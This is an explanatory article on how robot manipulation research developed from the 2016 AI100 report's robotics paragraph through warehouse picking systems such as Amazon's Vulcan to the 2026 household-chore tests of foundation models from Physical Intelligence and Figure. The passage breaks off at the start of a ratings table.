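# Robots that handle objects safely: the robotics direction in the 2016 AI100 report and progress to 2026

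## What the 2016 report said about robots

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University programme that recruits a panel of experts every five years to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. The first panel published its report in September 2016, with one six-sentence paragraph on robotics. The panel wrote that robots could already move around buildings, and that researchers were now trying to teach them to handle objects. The aim was for robots to apply what they learned to new situations, and to learn without damaging themselves or hurting anyone.

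AI100 grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI that met in 2008 and 2009. According to AI100, the panel's questions proved too large for a single study, so the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed one lasting a century, and Stanford accepted the idea in 2014. A standing committee recruits each panel and sets its questions. It chose Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin to chair the first panel, with sixteen other members from universities, companies, law, policy and economics. Three of them were roboticists: Rodney Brooks, then at the robot maker Rethink Robotics, Greg Hager of Johns Hopkins University and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the panel's report, covers a typical North American city and leaves out military uses. In the preface, the standing committee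 hoped that readers would learn from the report's failures of prediction as well as its successes.

The robotics paragraph is in Section I, which surveys eleven "hot" areas of research and is still online as AI100's *AI Research Trends (Annotated)*. The panel chose these areas because they were getting more attention than others, and added that they were "not necessarily more important or valuable than other ones". So the paragraph describes a direction of research, without a test that a robot must pass, a success rate or a deadline. Anyone grading it ten years later has to supply the standard.

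### Crossing a room and lifting a mug

The panel began with what robots could already do: "Robotic navigation, at least in static environments, is largely solved." In a static environment, nothing moves except the robot. The robot can build a map, estimate its position on it, plan a route, and correct its course by measuring its position again as it drives. The panel's claim does not cover the many places where people, vehicles or animals are also moving.

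The panel said that current efforts were about training a robot to interact with the world "in generalizable and predictable ways". It called manipulation a "natural requirement" of interactive environments. Manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by physical contact, such as by grasping, inserting, folding or wiping.

Manipulation is much harder than navigation, partly because it leaves less room for error. Suppose a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to lift an 8 cm wide mug from a table. The gripper opens to 10 cm, which leaves 1 cm to spare on each side. If the arm reaches in from the front and is off to one side by between 1 and 9 cm, a finger hits the mug and shoves it or tips it over. If it is off by 10 cm, the gripper misses the mug entirely. A wheeled robot 40 cm wide, driving through an 80 cm doorway, has 20 cm to spare on each side. A 10 cm error still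 leaves it well clear of the frame, and it can straighten up on the other side.

More accurate aim would solve only part of the problem of handling objects. A robot can cross a room without touching anything, but it has to touch a mug to lift it, and the result depends on friction, weight and how full the mug is, none of which a camera measures directly. Mistakes are also harder to correct, since a robot can return to its route after drifting off it but cannot undo a spill. The environment is not static either, because moving the mug changes the scene.

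A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into its next movement. For the mug, the input at time t, written o(t), might be a camera image, the angles of the arm's joints and the opening of the gripper. The output a(t) is a small movement of the joints and fingers. The policy is a function π with a(t) = π(o(t)), which the robot computes many times a second until it has lifted the mug. Researchers are interested in training policies because an engineer can write one by hand for one mug on one marked spot, but nobody can do so for every mug in every kitchen.

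Generalization is success with objects, rooms, tasks or robot bodies that were absent from the training data. A robot generalizes a little when it lifts a familiar mug from a new spot on the same table, and much more when it lifts a glass jug in a stranger's kitchen. A video of a robot at work usually doesn't show how well it generalizes. A decade later, a review of robot manipulation by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, still described generalization as the main bottleneck and warned readers not to assume it unless a demonstration had explicitly shown it.

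The panel did not define "predictable", but it probably meant that an engineer, or a person standing nearby, can tell beforehand what the robot will do. This conflicts somewhat with the other half of the phrase, though the panel wanted both qualities. A hand-written rule for handling one mug in one spot is highly predictable but doesn't work on another table. A trained policy may handle a hundred different mugs and then fail on another for no apparent reason.

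Predictability also differs from safety. An arm that swings across the table at full speed every time someone switches it on is predictable, but it can break a wrist. The panel named predictability as part of the goal and mentioned safety later in the paragraph, as a condition on one way of learning.

### Labelled data and trial and error

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had already transformed computer vision by 2016. AI100's panel put this down to large-scale computing, refinements of the algorithms and large data sets, gathered above all from the internet. In robotics, it wrote, the revolution was "only beginning", in large part because large labelled data sets were so much harder to acquire. (A few laboratories had by then set arms to practise grasping by the thousand.)

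Labelled data are examples paired with the right answer. A program that recognizes objects can learn from photographs labelled with words such as "mug". The web is full of photographs, and a person can label one in a second or two. A policy that lifts mugs learns from what the robot senses at each instant, labelled with the correct movement at that instant. Nobody posts those labels online, so somebody has to guide a real arm through the whole lift many times, in real time, and the recordings work best for that arm and gripper. If the panel was right, the obstacle was largely a shortage of data, and easier ways of recording robots at work should reduce it.

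The panel saw reinforcement learning as another possible way round the shortage, writing that it "obviates the requirement of labeled data" and "may help bridge this gap". In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. The robot gets a score, called the reward, instead of the right answer, so nobody has to know which joint should have moved, or when. For the mug, the reward might be 1 if the mug is clear of the table at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts π to raise the expected total reward over an attempt, E[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)], where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step.

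The panel had reason to write "may". It noted that reinforcement learning had existed for decades without great success in practice, mainly because of problems of representation and scaling, and that deep learning had only recently given it a "shot in the arm". The panel's main example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten the human champion at the board game Go. But AlphaGo first learned from a database of games by human experts and then improved by playing against itself, so trial and error built on human data rather than replacing it. A robot also needs some way to tell whether an attempt worked. The rules of Go determine who won, but in a kitchen a person or a sensor has to check where the mug is.

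A robot can also do damage while it learns. The panel wrote of exploring "a policy space", meaning the set of all policies that a system could adopt. If the policy is a neural network, each setting of its numerical weights is one point in that space, and the robot cannot find the good points without trying some bad ones. Early in training, most of the policies it tries are bad. A bad policy for Go only loses a simulated game, but a bad policy for handling the mug can drive the gripper into the table, strip a gear or throw hot coffee at someone nearby. The panel therefore said that systems must be able to explore "without committing errors that harm the system itself or others".

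This condition protects both the robot and the people around it, but it applies only to exploration, when the robot is still trying things out. The paragraph doesn't discuss injuries caused by trained robots at work, and it proposes no method of exploring safely, though researchers have since developed several. Elsewhere, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* lists "safe and reliable hardware" as a main difficulty for transport and service robots, but that concerns how the machine is engineered, which is separate from what it learns.

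The panel expected advances in computer vision and in force and touch sensing, many of them driven by machine learning, to remain "key enablers" of progress. To pick up the mug, a robot uses vision to find it and its handle. A force sensor in the wrist detects that the gripper has hit the table, or that the mug is heavier than it looked. Touch sensors in the fingertips can detect the mug starting to slip, when the hand may be blocking the camera's view. In 2016 these senses were at very different stages. Computers had begun to beat people at some narrowly defined visual classification tasks, according to the same survey, but the panel reported nothing comparable for touch. Even in vision, recognizing that a picture contains a mug is easier than locating its rim to within a centimetre.

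### The forecast for home robots

The robotics paragraph has no dates, but the panel did supply some in its chapter on home and service robots. Robots had been slow to enter the home, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, conceded, and those already there were mostly vacuum cleaners. They saw signs that this would change within fifteen years, and gave these reasons:

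- Companies such as Amazon Robotics and Uber were developing large economies of scale.
- Phone-chip makers were selling cheap modules more powerful than the supercomputers of less than ten years before, so that a low-cost robot could run far more AI on board.
- Cloud computing would speed up the release of new software. It would also let robots pool data from many homes, and machine learning on the pooled data would then improve the robots already in use.
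- Deep learning had brought great advances in speech understanding and image labelling, which would help robots deal with the people they lived with.
- Cheap 3D sensors, a by-product of video gaming, had drawn thousands of researchers into work on 3D perception.
- Low-cost, safe robot arms had reached hundreds of laboratories in the previous three years.

The new arms had prompted a new class of research on manipulation, which the panel thought would "eventually be applicable in the home, perhaps around 2025". This was a tentative forecast of when the research would become usable, and it did not promise that household robots would be on sale by then. The panel was more cautious in the overview of the full report. It expected special-purpose robots to deliver packages, clean offices and enhance security, but it thought technical constraints and the high cost of reliable mechanical devices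 would limit commercial robots to "narrowly defined applications for the foreseeable future".

Most of the panel's reasons have little to do with handling objects. Better chips, cloud software and speech would help a robot that talks or vacuums as much as one that lifts mugs, and the panel observed that the more than half a dozen home-robot startups of the day were focusing mainly on social interaction. Pooling data from many homes is relevant to manipulation, since it would ease the data shortage that the panel blamed for the slow arrival of deep learning in robotics. But robots must already be handling objects in many homes to gather that data there, and robots that only vacuum would gather little of it.

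Brooks, who signed the forecast and had also co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was sceptical when the forecast date arrived. In September 2025 he wrote that "today's humanoid robots will not learn how to be dexterous", as Fortune (2025) reported. The 2016 forecast did not depend on humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human shape, so he was not strictly retracting it. His remark does suggest that at least one of the panel's roboticists thought skilled hands were still some way off.

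### The AI100 reports of 2021 and 2026

Robots are not prominent in the headline findings of the two later panels. The second report's main conclusion was about AI as a whole. It was that AI had made a major leap from the laboratory into people's lives, according to *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the announcement from Stanford HAI, which runs AI100.

The third report came out on November 10, 2026, from a panel of twelve chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces its twelve key takeaways, none of which mentions robots. Their topics include the scaling of generative AI, science, investment, the concentration of the industry, cybersecurity, warfare, faked recordings and governance. The full report may still discuss robots, so the list is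 mainly evidence of the panel's priorities. The 2016 panel went through research areas one at a time, which guaranteed robotics a paragraph. The 2026 panel instead answered twelve standing questions about AI in general and compared the answers with those of 2021.

Two of the 2026 panel's themes are relevant to the 2016 report's paragraph on robotics. The panel looked back at the predictions of 2021 and asked why people in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), a summary of a talk by Wooldridge. It also found that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Stanford AI100 report*. The 2016 panel had made much the same complaint about a lack of data in robotics. However, language model developers could first draw on the contents of the internet, while roboticists in 2016 had no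 comparable stock of recorded movements.

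## Picking up objects: from the 2016 laboratory to the warehouse

### Robots that labelled their own grasps

When the AI100 panel complained that robotics lacked labelled data, two laboratories had already found a way to produce some. A robot can check whether it is holding something more easily than it can judge whether it has folded a shirt well. It can reach into a pile, close its gripper, check whether it has picked anything up, and save the camera image and movement with the outcome as the label, so no person has to label the data.

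In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) collected grasping data with one robot at Carnegie Mellon University, a two-armed Baxter from Rethink Robotics. For each attempt, the robot chose a random point near an object on a cluttered table and a random angle for its two-fingered gripper. It then lowered the gripper, closed the fingers and lifted, and a force sensor in the gripper detected whether it was holding anything. People only had to switch the robot on and put objects on the table. The robot made about 50,000 attempts in 700 hours, while comparable experiments had used a few hundred.

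Random grasps succeeded about 8% of the time. Pinto and Gupta used the results to train a neural network that took a small patch of the image and estimated whether a grasp there would hold at each of 18 gripper angles. When they used the network to choose the next attempts, the success rate rose to 38%. In the final tests, the robot succeeded on 66% of its attempts with new objects and 73% with familiar ones. On recorded grasps of new objects, the network predicted the outcome correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with 62% for the best hand-written rule. It also did much better when it started from a network already trained on ordinary labelled photographs.

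Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google scaled this up to between 6 and 14 arms and about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months (*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, 2016). Their robots also kept looking while they reached, whereas Baxter chose a grasp and then carried it out without checking.

Each grasp attempt had up to ten steps, the last of which was closing the gripper. The robot counted an attempt as successful if the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart. To detect thin objects, it also compared photographs of the bin taken before and after it dropped whatever it held. The researchers then paired every image from the attempt with the outcome and with the movement v from the gripper's position at that moment to its final position. They used these examples to train a network g(I, v) to estimate the probability that, given image I, moving the gripper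 by v and closing it would produce a successful grasp.

The trained network does not move the arm by itself. A short program uses it as follows:

1. The camera takes an image I.
2. The program draws 64 possible movements at random, and the network scores each one.
3. The program keeps the six best, draws 64 new movements from the region around them, and scores those. After three rounds it takes the best movement, v*.
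4. It compares v* with closing the gripper on the spot. If closing now scores more than 90% as well, the gripper closes. If it scores half as well or less, the gripper is probably in a bad place, so the arm lifts it before moving. In between, the arm simply makes the movement v*.
5. Unless the gripper has closed, the program starts again with a new image, two to five times a second.

If an object rolls away or the camera sits slightly askew, the next image shows the error and the next movement can correct it. Levine and colleagues tested the method on objects absent from the training data. In one test the robot emptied a bin, and in another it put each object back after lifting it. The failure rates were:

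| Method | First 10 grasps | First 20 | First 30 | 100 grasps, objects put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 69% |
| Hand-designed rules and a depth camera | 32.5% | 35.0% | 50.8% | 35% |
| Trained network, one look before moving | 27.5% | 38.7% | 33.7% | 43% |
| Trained network, repeated looks | 10.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20% |

The last two rows used the same training data, so most of the difference between them probably comes from looking again. The hand-designed system could have done better with a closer camera. Its camera was about a metre away and could not make out small, flat objects, and Levine and colleagues acknowledged that many practical systems put the camera on the wrist. More training data also helped. The failure rate over 30 grasps fell from 47.5% with roughly the first eighth of the attempts to 25% with half of them, and it was still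 falling when all the data had been used.

This solved the labelling problem for grasping, but much less so for manipulation in general. The robots learned one skill, pinching something from above in an open bin, and they lifted whatever was easiest to lift. Levine and colleagues warned that the network would not readily work on a very different arm, or on shelves and in narrow compartments. Another skill would need its own months of robot time and an equally easy way to check the outcome. Exploration was also unusually harmless here, because a missed grasp in a metal bin wastes only a few seconds and the main damage was uneven wear on the grippers.

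### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Amazon needed help picking products from warehouse shelves, and in 2015 it launched the Amazon Picking Challenge, in which robots attempted this task. In *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, Correll, Romano and Wurman (2016) surveyed the 26 teams that took part and described the task as a simplified form of filling orders.

Sixteen teams reached the 2016 finals, which had two tasks. In the picking task, the robot had to take 12 listed items from a shelf with 12 narrow bins and put them in a plastic tote within 15 minutes, with no human help. In the stowing task, it had to move 12 items from the tote to the shelf. The items came from a set of 39 that the teams could study beforehand, including books, clothes and a dumbbell.

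Team Delft, a joint entry from Delft University of Technology and Delft Robotics, won both parts. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) describes how the robot worked. A camera on the gripper photographed the bin, and a neural network found the wanted item. For rigid items, the software matched the 3D image to a stored model to work out how the item was lying. It then listed possible grasps and looked for a path in and out that touched nothing else. The arm carried out the whole plan, usually with a suction cup, and the robot checked the vacuum to see whether it had the item. When the robot found no safe path, it could move other items out of the way or come back later.

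The robot stowed 11 of the 12 items in just over seven minutes. In the picking task it picked 9 of 12 in almost 15 minutes, dropped one and could not pick the other two, an error rate of 25% on a tiny sample. Hernandez and colleagues gave the robot's speed as about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person. The stowing run fits the robot's stated speed, but the picking run works out at only about 37 items an hour.

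Hernandez and colleagues blamed the robot's main trouble on their decision to treat every contact, except with the target item, as a collision to avoid. In a full bin, the robot often cannot reach an item without brushing against its neighbours, so the software kept rejecting plans. Vision was a smaller problem, since the network recognized the products almost flawlessly. The team concluded that a reliable robot would need force feedback and a gripper with some give, which supports the AI100 panel's view that force and touch sensing would be key to progress.

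### How Vulcan uses touch

Amazon presented Vulcan, a system that does both halves of the contest task in working warehouses, in May 2025. It uses separate robots for stowing and picking. They work on fabric shelving units called pods, which mobile robots carry to them. Amazon says each compartment is about a foot square and holds up to ten items. Elastic bands across the front stop items falling out, but they also get in the way of cameras and grippers.

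*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the stowing robot works. A person first takes items out of totes, checks them and puts them on a conveyor, which fills a rack of 32 slots. Cameras photograph the pod, and networks, trained to work despite the bands, outline the items in each bin. Software predicts how much room the robot could make in each bin and matches items to bins. One machine then hooks the bands aside, while an arm holds the new item between two paddles and, if the bin needs rearranging, slides a thin aluminium plank in beside the items already there.

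The arm pushes the contents sideways with a controlled force, which a sensor at the base of the plank measures. When the contents stop giving way, the position of the plank shows how wide the gap is. If the new item is too wide for the gap, the robot returns it to the rack. Otherwise, small conveyor belts in the paddles feed it in. Vulcan therefore senses touch mostly by measuring force at the tool, without anything like a sensitive skin.

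This helps because camera images don't show how far a bag of clothes will squash. From images alone, the system underestimated the available space by 36 mm on average. After it had pushed on a bin's contents, its later estimates had an average error close to zero, although single estimates still varied by about 34 mm. Force sensing works less well with soft things. Hudson and colleagues describe a toy in a plastic bag that caught on the edge of a bin, bent and slid to the floor because it was too soft for the robot to detect the problem by force. They think the robot will also have to watch the item as it goes in.

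Over 100,000 attempts, the robot stowed the item correctly 85.9% of the time. In another 9.3% it failed but kept hold of the item, which only caused a delay. The remaining 4.8% were defects that could need a person to fix, mostly items on the floor. The robot damaged something in about 0.2% of attempts. Its success rate was 91% when the bin already had room and 67% when it had to push things aside. In March 2025 it stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. That is much closer to human speed than Team Delft got, although one person now does the first sorting for every three robots.

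The picking robot relies more on vision. Amazon describes an arm with a suction cup and a camera, which is used to check that nothing else comes out with the target item. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports results that Amazon's researchers published from the robot's first months in use. Between January and March 2025 the robot received 6,561 requests, which software had already screened for suitability. It tried to pull out the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690, which is 91% of its attempts but only 71% of all requests. It passed about 19% of requests to people before touching the item, because it could not deal with the bands or find a safe way to pick.

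Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item it stores. Church's *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout* describes weekly gatherings where Amazon's engineers watch videos of their robots' failures, such as squeezing yoghurt pouches too hard or bringing down ten shampoo bottles while picking one.

Reliability may have improved since early 2025, but it is hard to say by how much. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, puts it at over 99% in warehouse deployments of this kind, based on interviews with roboticists. The published stowing results are well below that, even if only defects count as failures. The roboticists may have been describing easier jobs, such as unloading boxes, or counting failures differently.

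The same review lists as a limitation that Vulcan works in a "humanless zone", with staff at other stations. The likely reason is that its touch sensing is in the tool. The sensor on the plank can detect a book resisting, but not the arm's elbow hitting a passer-by. Keeping people out is simpler than making the whole machine safe to bump into. Vulcan can still make the staff's work safer, because it concentrates on the highest and lowest shelves, which people can reach only by climbing a stepladder or crouching.

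### Why warehouses came first

Amazon automated transport long before it automated picking. In 2012 it bought Kiva, whose robots drive under a shelving unit and carry it to a worker, who still picks out the goods. By October 2026 the company had more than a million robots, Huxiu reports, but only a few thousand were arms that grasp products or parcels. These numbers still reflect the panel's contrast between moving around and handling objects. Amazon expected to more than double its arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. Some projects have ended early. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented a system of several coordinated arms that Amazon had stopped using by February 2026.

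Rivière and Denain argue that picking succeeded in warehouses because the task is simple and the surroundings are stable and can be designed around the robot. Vulcan's stowing station, for example, has its own lighting, and a person keeps liquids and damaged goods out. The arm always starts from the same few positions and ends in front of the same bins, so engineers could compute about 300,000 collision-free movements in advance, and the robot only has to look one up and adjust it slightly. But engineers can't control the variety of goods. A single warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and new ones keep arriving. So the robot has to generalize widely across objects, but it hardly has to adapt to new places or tasks.

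A successful stow also takes only about 11 to 14 seconds, and the system can usually detect afterwards whether an attempt worked. That makes a warehouse a good place to collect the kind of data that Levine's arms gathered in a laboratory. Amazon's Robin arms, which lift parcels off a conveyor with suction cups, use a model trained on past picks to predict which grasp is most likely to work. In a production test with more than a million picks per method, the model cut the failure rate from 7.7% to 6.3%, according to Huxiu. *Stow* reports a similar gain from a learned model of risk, which raised the stowing rate by about 7%. But engineers wrote the stowing robot's movements by hand, and learning mainly helps the robot to see and to choose which movement to use.

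Finally, a robot can leave the items it can't pick to a person. A robot that handles three-quarters of the products is useful if someone nearby can handle the rest, and its makers can then work on the most common failures. The robotics company Nomagic worked on such failures at a Swiss online retailer, using a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Nomagic says this roughly halved how often its robots needed human help, Fortune (2026) reports.

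However, handing work over to people adds to the traffic on the floor, because a mobile robot has to carry the whole pod to a human station when Vulcan fails to handle an item. Amazon's researchers therefore want to predict more accurately which requests Vulcan will fail, so that those pods go straight to a person.

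## Household chores in homes the robot has never seen

Unlike Vulcan, a household robot has to cope with new rooms as well as new objects, and its owner will want it to do more than one job. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting, rather than performing feats of agility. The company builds robot foundation models, which are trained on broad data from many tasks, and often many robots, then used directly or adapted to particular jobs.

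Pretrained models have largely replaced training from scratch for difficult manipulation. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks uses one. They also cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which a pretrained model did at least as well as single-task models on nearly every task, based on 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation.

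### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model is a robot foundation model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Physical Intelligence released its first one, π0, in October 2024. It combines a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text to connect words such as "mug" with what a camera records, and a smaller network called the action expert. The action expert uses the vision-language model's output and the positions of the robot's joints to produce a short sequence of up to 50 movements. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new images and repeats the process.

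The action expert starts from random numbers and turns them into movements by a method called flow matching. To train it, the developers take a sequence of movements A from a recorded demonstration and a sequence of random noise ε of the same size. They pick a number τ between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Training then adjusts the network v to make the following error as small as possible on average, where o is what the robot senses and ℓ is the instruction:

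‖v(A(τ), τ, o, ℓ) − (A − ε)‖²

In words, the network receives a partly scrambled movement and learns to predict the direction and distance from the noise to the real movement.

Suppose the demonstrator moved the gripper 4 cm to the left and the random number is −2. At τ = 0.5, the mixture is halfway between them, at 1, and the correct prediction is the difference, 4 − (−2) = 6. At work, the robot has no recorded movement to aim for, so it draws a random number, say −2 again, and adds a tenth of the network's prediction ten times. If the prediction stays at 6, the result is −2 + 10 × 0.6 = 4, which is the demonstrator's movement. The real model does this for every joint and every instant in the sequence at once.

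People do the same job in different ways, so a network that predicts the movement directly may average their movements. If half the demonstrators reach round a jug to the left and half to the right, the average would hit the jug. With flow matching, some samples of random noise lead to the left-hand route and others to the right-hand one.

π0.5, which followed in April 2025, adds a planning step. When a person tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, the model first generates a smaller instruction, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements for it.

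### Recordings of robots and of people

Flow matching needs recorded movements, so the data shortage that the AI100 panel described in 2016 still matters. The most direct remedy is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the images and movements. Unlike self-labelled grasping, teleoperation works for jobs such as folding a shirt, but every hour of data takes up the time of both a person and a robot.

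Developers can get more out of these recordings by pooling them across robots. π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, covering seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks. Different arms need different joint movements, but much of a task stays the same, such as where to grip a plate. Captioned pictures from the web also help, by teaching a model what a colander looks like and that it probably belongs in a kitchen.

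π0.5 relied heavily on both. Its developers had only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household chores, and 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, according to the accompanying paper, *π0.5* (2025). When the researchers left out the data from other kinds of robot, performance fell considerably. Leaving out the web data mainly hurt the robot's ability to follow instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object.

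Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids, hopes to teach its robots from recordings of people, which can be made without a robot. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. It also described robots that had learned to navigate cluttered spaces using only video filmed from a person's point of view, though the test covered only navigation.

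Figure has since built a much larger dataset of human activity called Index. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that more than 90,000 people contribute to it each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second. That is about 50,000 hours a day, whereas Pinto and Gupta's robot spent 700 hours collecting its whole set of grasps. However, a recording of a person contains no commands for a robot's joints, and a human hand differs from a robot's, so the value of Index depends on how much of the skill carries over from people to robots.

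### Tests in new homes and on new robots

Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on data from different numbers of homes, up to 104, to measure how much the additional homes helped. It tested them on chores such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed, and compared them with a model trained on data from the test homes themselves. The version trained on 104 homes performed nearly as well as the comparison model, although Rivière and Denain note that it often failed on the first try.

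Most of the remaining failures probably came from the difficulty of the movements rather than from unfamiliar rooms, because the model trained in the test homes did not do much better. This applies only to the few types of chore in the test. The company also ran the trials itself and gave partial credit for partly finished chores, so a customer can't tell from the scores how often the robot finishes the whole job.

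π0.7 tested generalization to a new robot body, a weak point of the grasping network that Levine and colleagues built in 2016. Levine later joined the team behind π0.7, in which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, had industrial arms fold clothes without any training examples of those arms folding. If skills carry over between robots this way, a company won't have to record every chore again for each new machine.

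Figure's test in September 2026 defined success more strictly. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 humanoid, running the Helix 2.5 model, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure ran 140 trials of each chore. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), 박정환's summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Figure gave no partial credit in its headline results, counted a trial as failed if a person had to step in for safety, and allowed the robot one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel.

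The test used homes and objects that were new to the robot, but chores it had been trained on. Engineers adapted a separate version of Helix 2.5 to each chore, using examples from other places, and used each version unchanged in all 30 homes. They also checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding in the test appeared in those examples.

Before this adaptation, Helix 2.5 had trained only on Index. Figure compared it with a model that had the same design and the same examples of the chores, but no earlier training:

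| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
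| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gives the overall rate without Index as 9% in its text, but the counts in its chart work out at 8%.

This is strong evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot useful skills, because the two models differed only in their data. The recordings also covered much more than the three tested chores, each of which made up at most 1.9% of Index, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article by Tencent's technology news service. But the model without Index was a weak baseline because it started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a pretrained vision-language model. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than pretraining on web data or recordings of other robots.

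Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02, which had learned from data collected in the place where it would work. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese technology article, Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate across the 30 new homes with half as much data for the chore. The article also describes the evaluation as blind, presumably meaning that the scorers did not know which model was controlling the robot.

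Adcock (2026), Figure's founder and chief executive, posted four hours of video from the homes, so outsiders can check some of these results. In one demonstration, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). At that speed, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last about seven hours, so the video probably shows only a selection. The homes may also have been easier than most. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, says they still looked a lot like well-lit show homes, though the robot succeeded at least once in every one.

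Competitors focused on the 183 failures. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, argued that the results proved that learning by imitation does not generalize. That is too strict a standard, because a model that makes two-thirds of the beds in homes it has never encountered does generalize, even if nobody would yet pay for the service.

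Sunday had reported that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%), but each of its trials covered one garment, whereas Figure's covered four towels. DYNA Robotics provides better evidence that reliable folding is possible. Rivière and Denain report that its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% of the results acceptable. DYNA's clients supply simple, uniform items, so its success rate may mainly reflect how much easier folding is when the towels and the workplace stay the same.

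Figure expects more data to close the gap. It trained models on four subsets of Index, each twice the size of the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly as the subsets grew. From the results for the three smaller subsets, the company could predict the result for the largest almost exactly. This is encouraging, but a robot that predicts movements more accurately does not necessarily finish more chores. Figure has not shown how far the error must fall before the robot can tidy a room nine times out of ten.

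In a rival approach, a general AI model directs the robot by calling ready-made skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT Astra this way to have a humanoid clear away cartons and fetch medicine from a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, with no extra training.

A general model can also supervise a vision-language-action model instead of replacing it. Anthropic found that supervision usually made the robot arm's performance slightly worse, even with the best supervisors. But the strongest general models helped on tasks that the vision-language-action model could not do alone.

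### Why long chores fail

A chore takes many steps, so even a small failure rate at each step makes failure of the whole chore much more likely. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a ten-step chore about 60% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 99% raises the completion rate to about 90%. A 56% success rate on a ten-step chore implies a success rate of about 94% per step.

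Tidying had the lowest success rate in Figure's results, but it also involved the most objects. By the same arithmetic, a 40% success rate with 14 toys works out at about 94% per toy, while 62% for four towels works out at only 89% per towel. The robot was therefore probably better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, and it failed more often at tidying because it had more chances to go wrong. Sunday's 99.1% per garment would give about 96% for four garments in a row.

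Rivière and Denain think that a robot that could handle laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would find a large market, even at about $20,000. To raise its success rate on a ten-step chore from 56% to 90%, a robot would have to cut its failure rate per step from about 6% to about 1%.

Real steps are not independent, partly because robots can recover from errors. In Figure's demonstration, the robot missed the last object on its first attempt, changed its angle and tried again. If a robot always gets a second try that is as likely to work as the first, a 76% success rate per attempt gives a 94% success rate for the step. Better recovery could therefore raise the success rate of a chore even if the robot's first attempts did not improve.

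Failures can also cluster. A towel that the robot spreads badly is harder to fold, and a cramped bedroom may spoil every attempt to make the bed. Some errors are impossible to correct. The robot can pick up a toy it has dropped, but it cannot fix overcooked pasta. Rivière and Denain cite the tight timing of cooking as one reason it is so difficult.

### Ratings from early 2026

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them in ordinary use:

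| Rating | Household | Industrial | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Cooking simple meals | Assembling IKEA furniture | |
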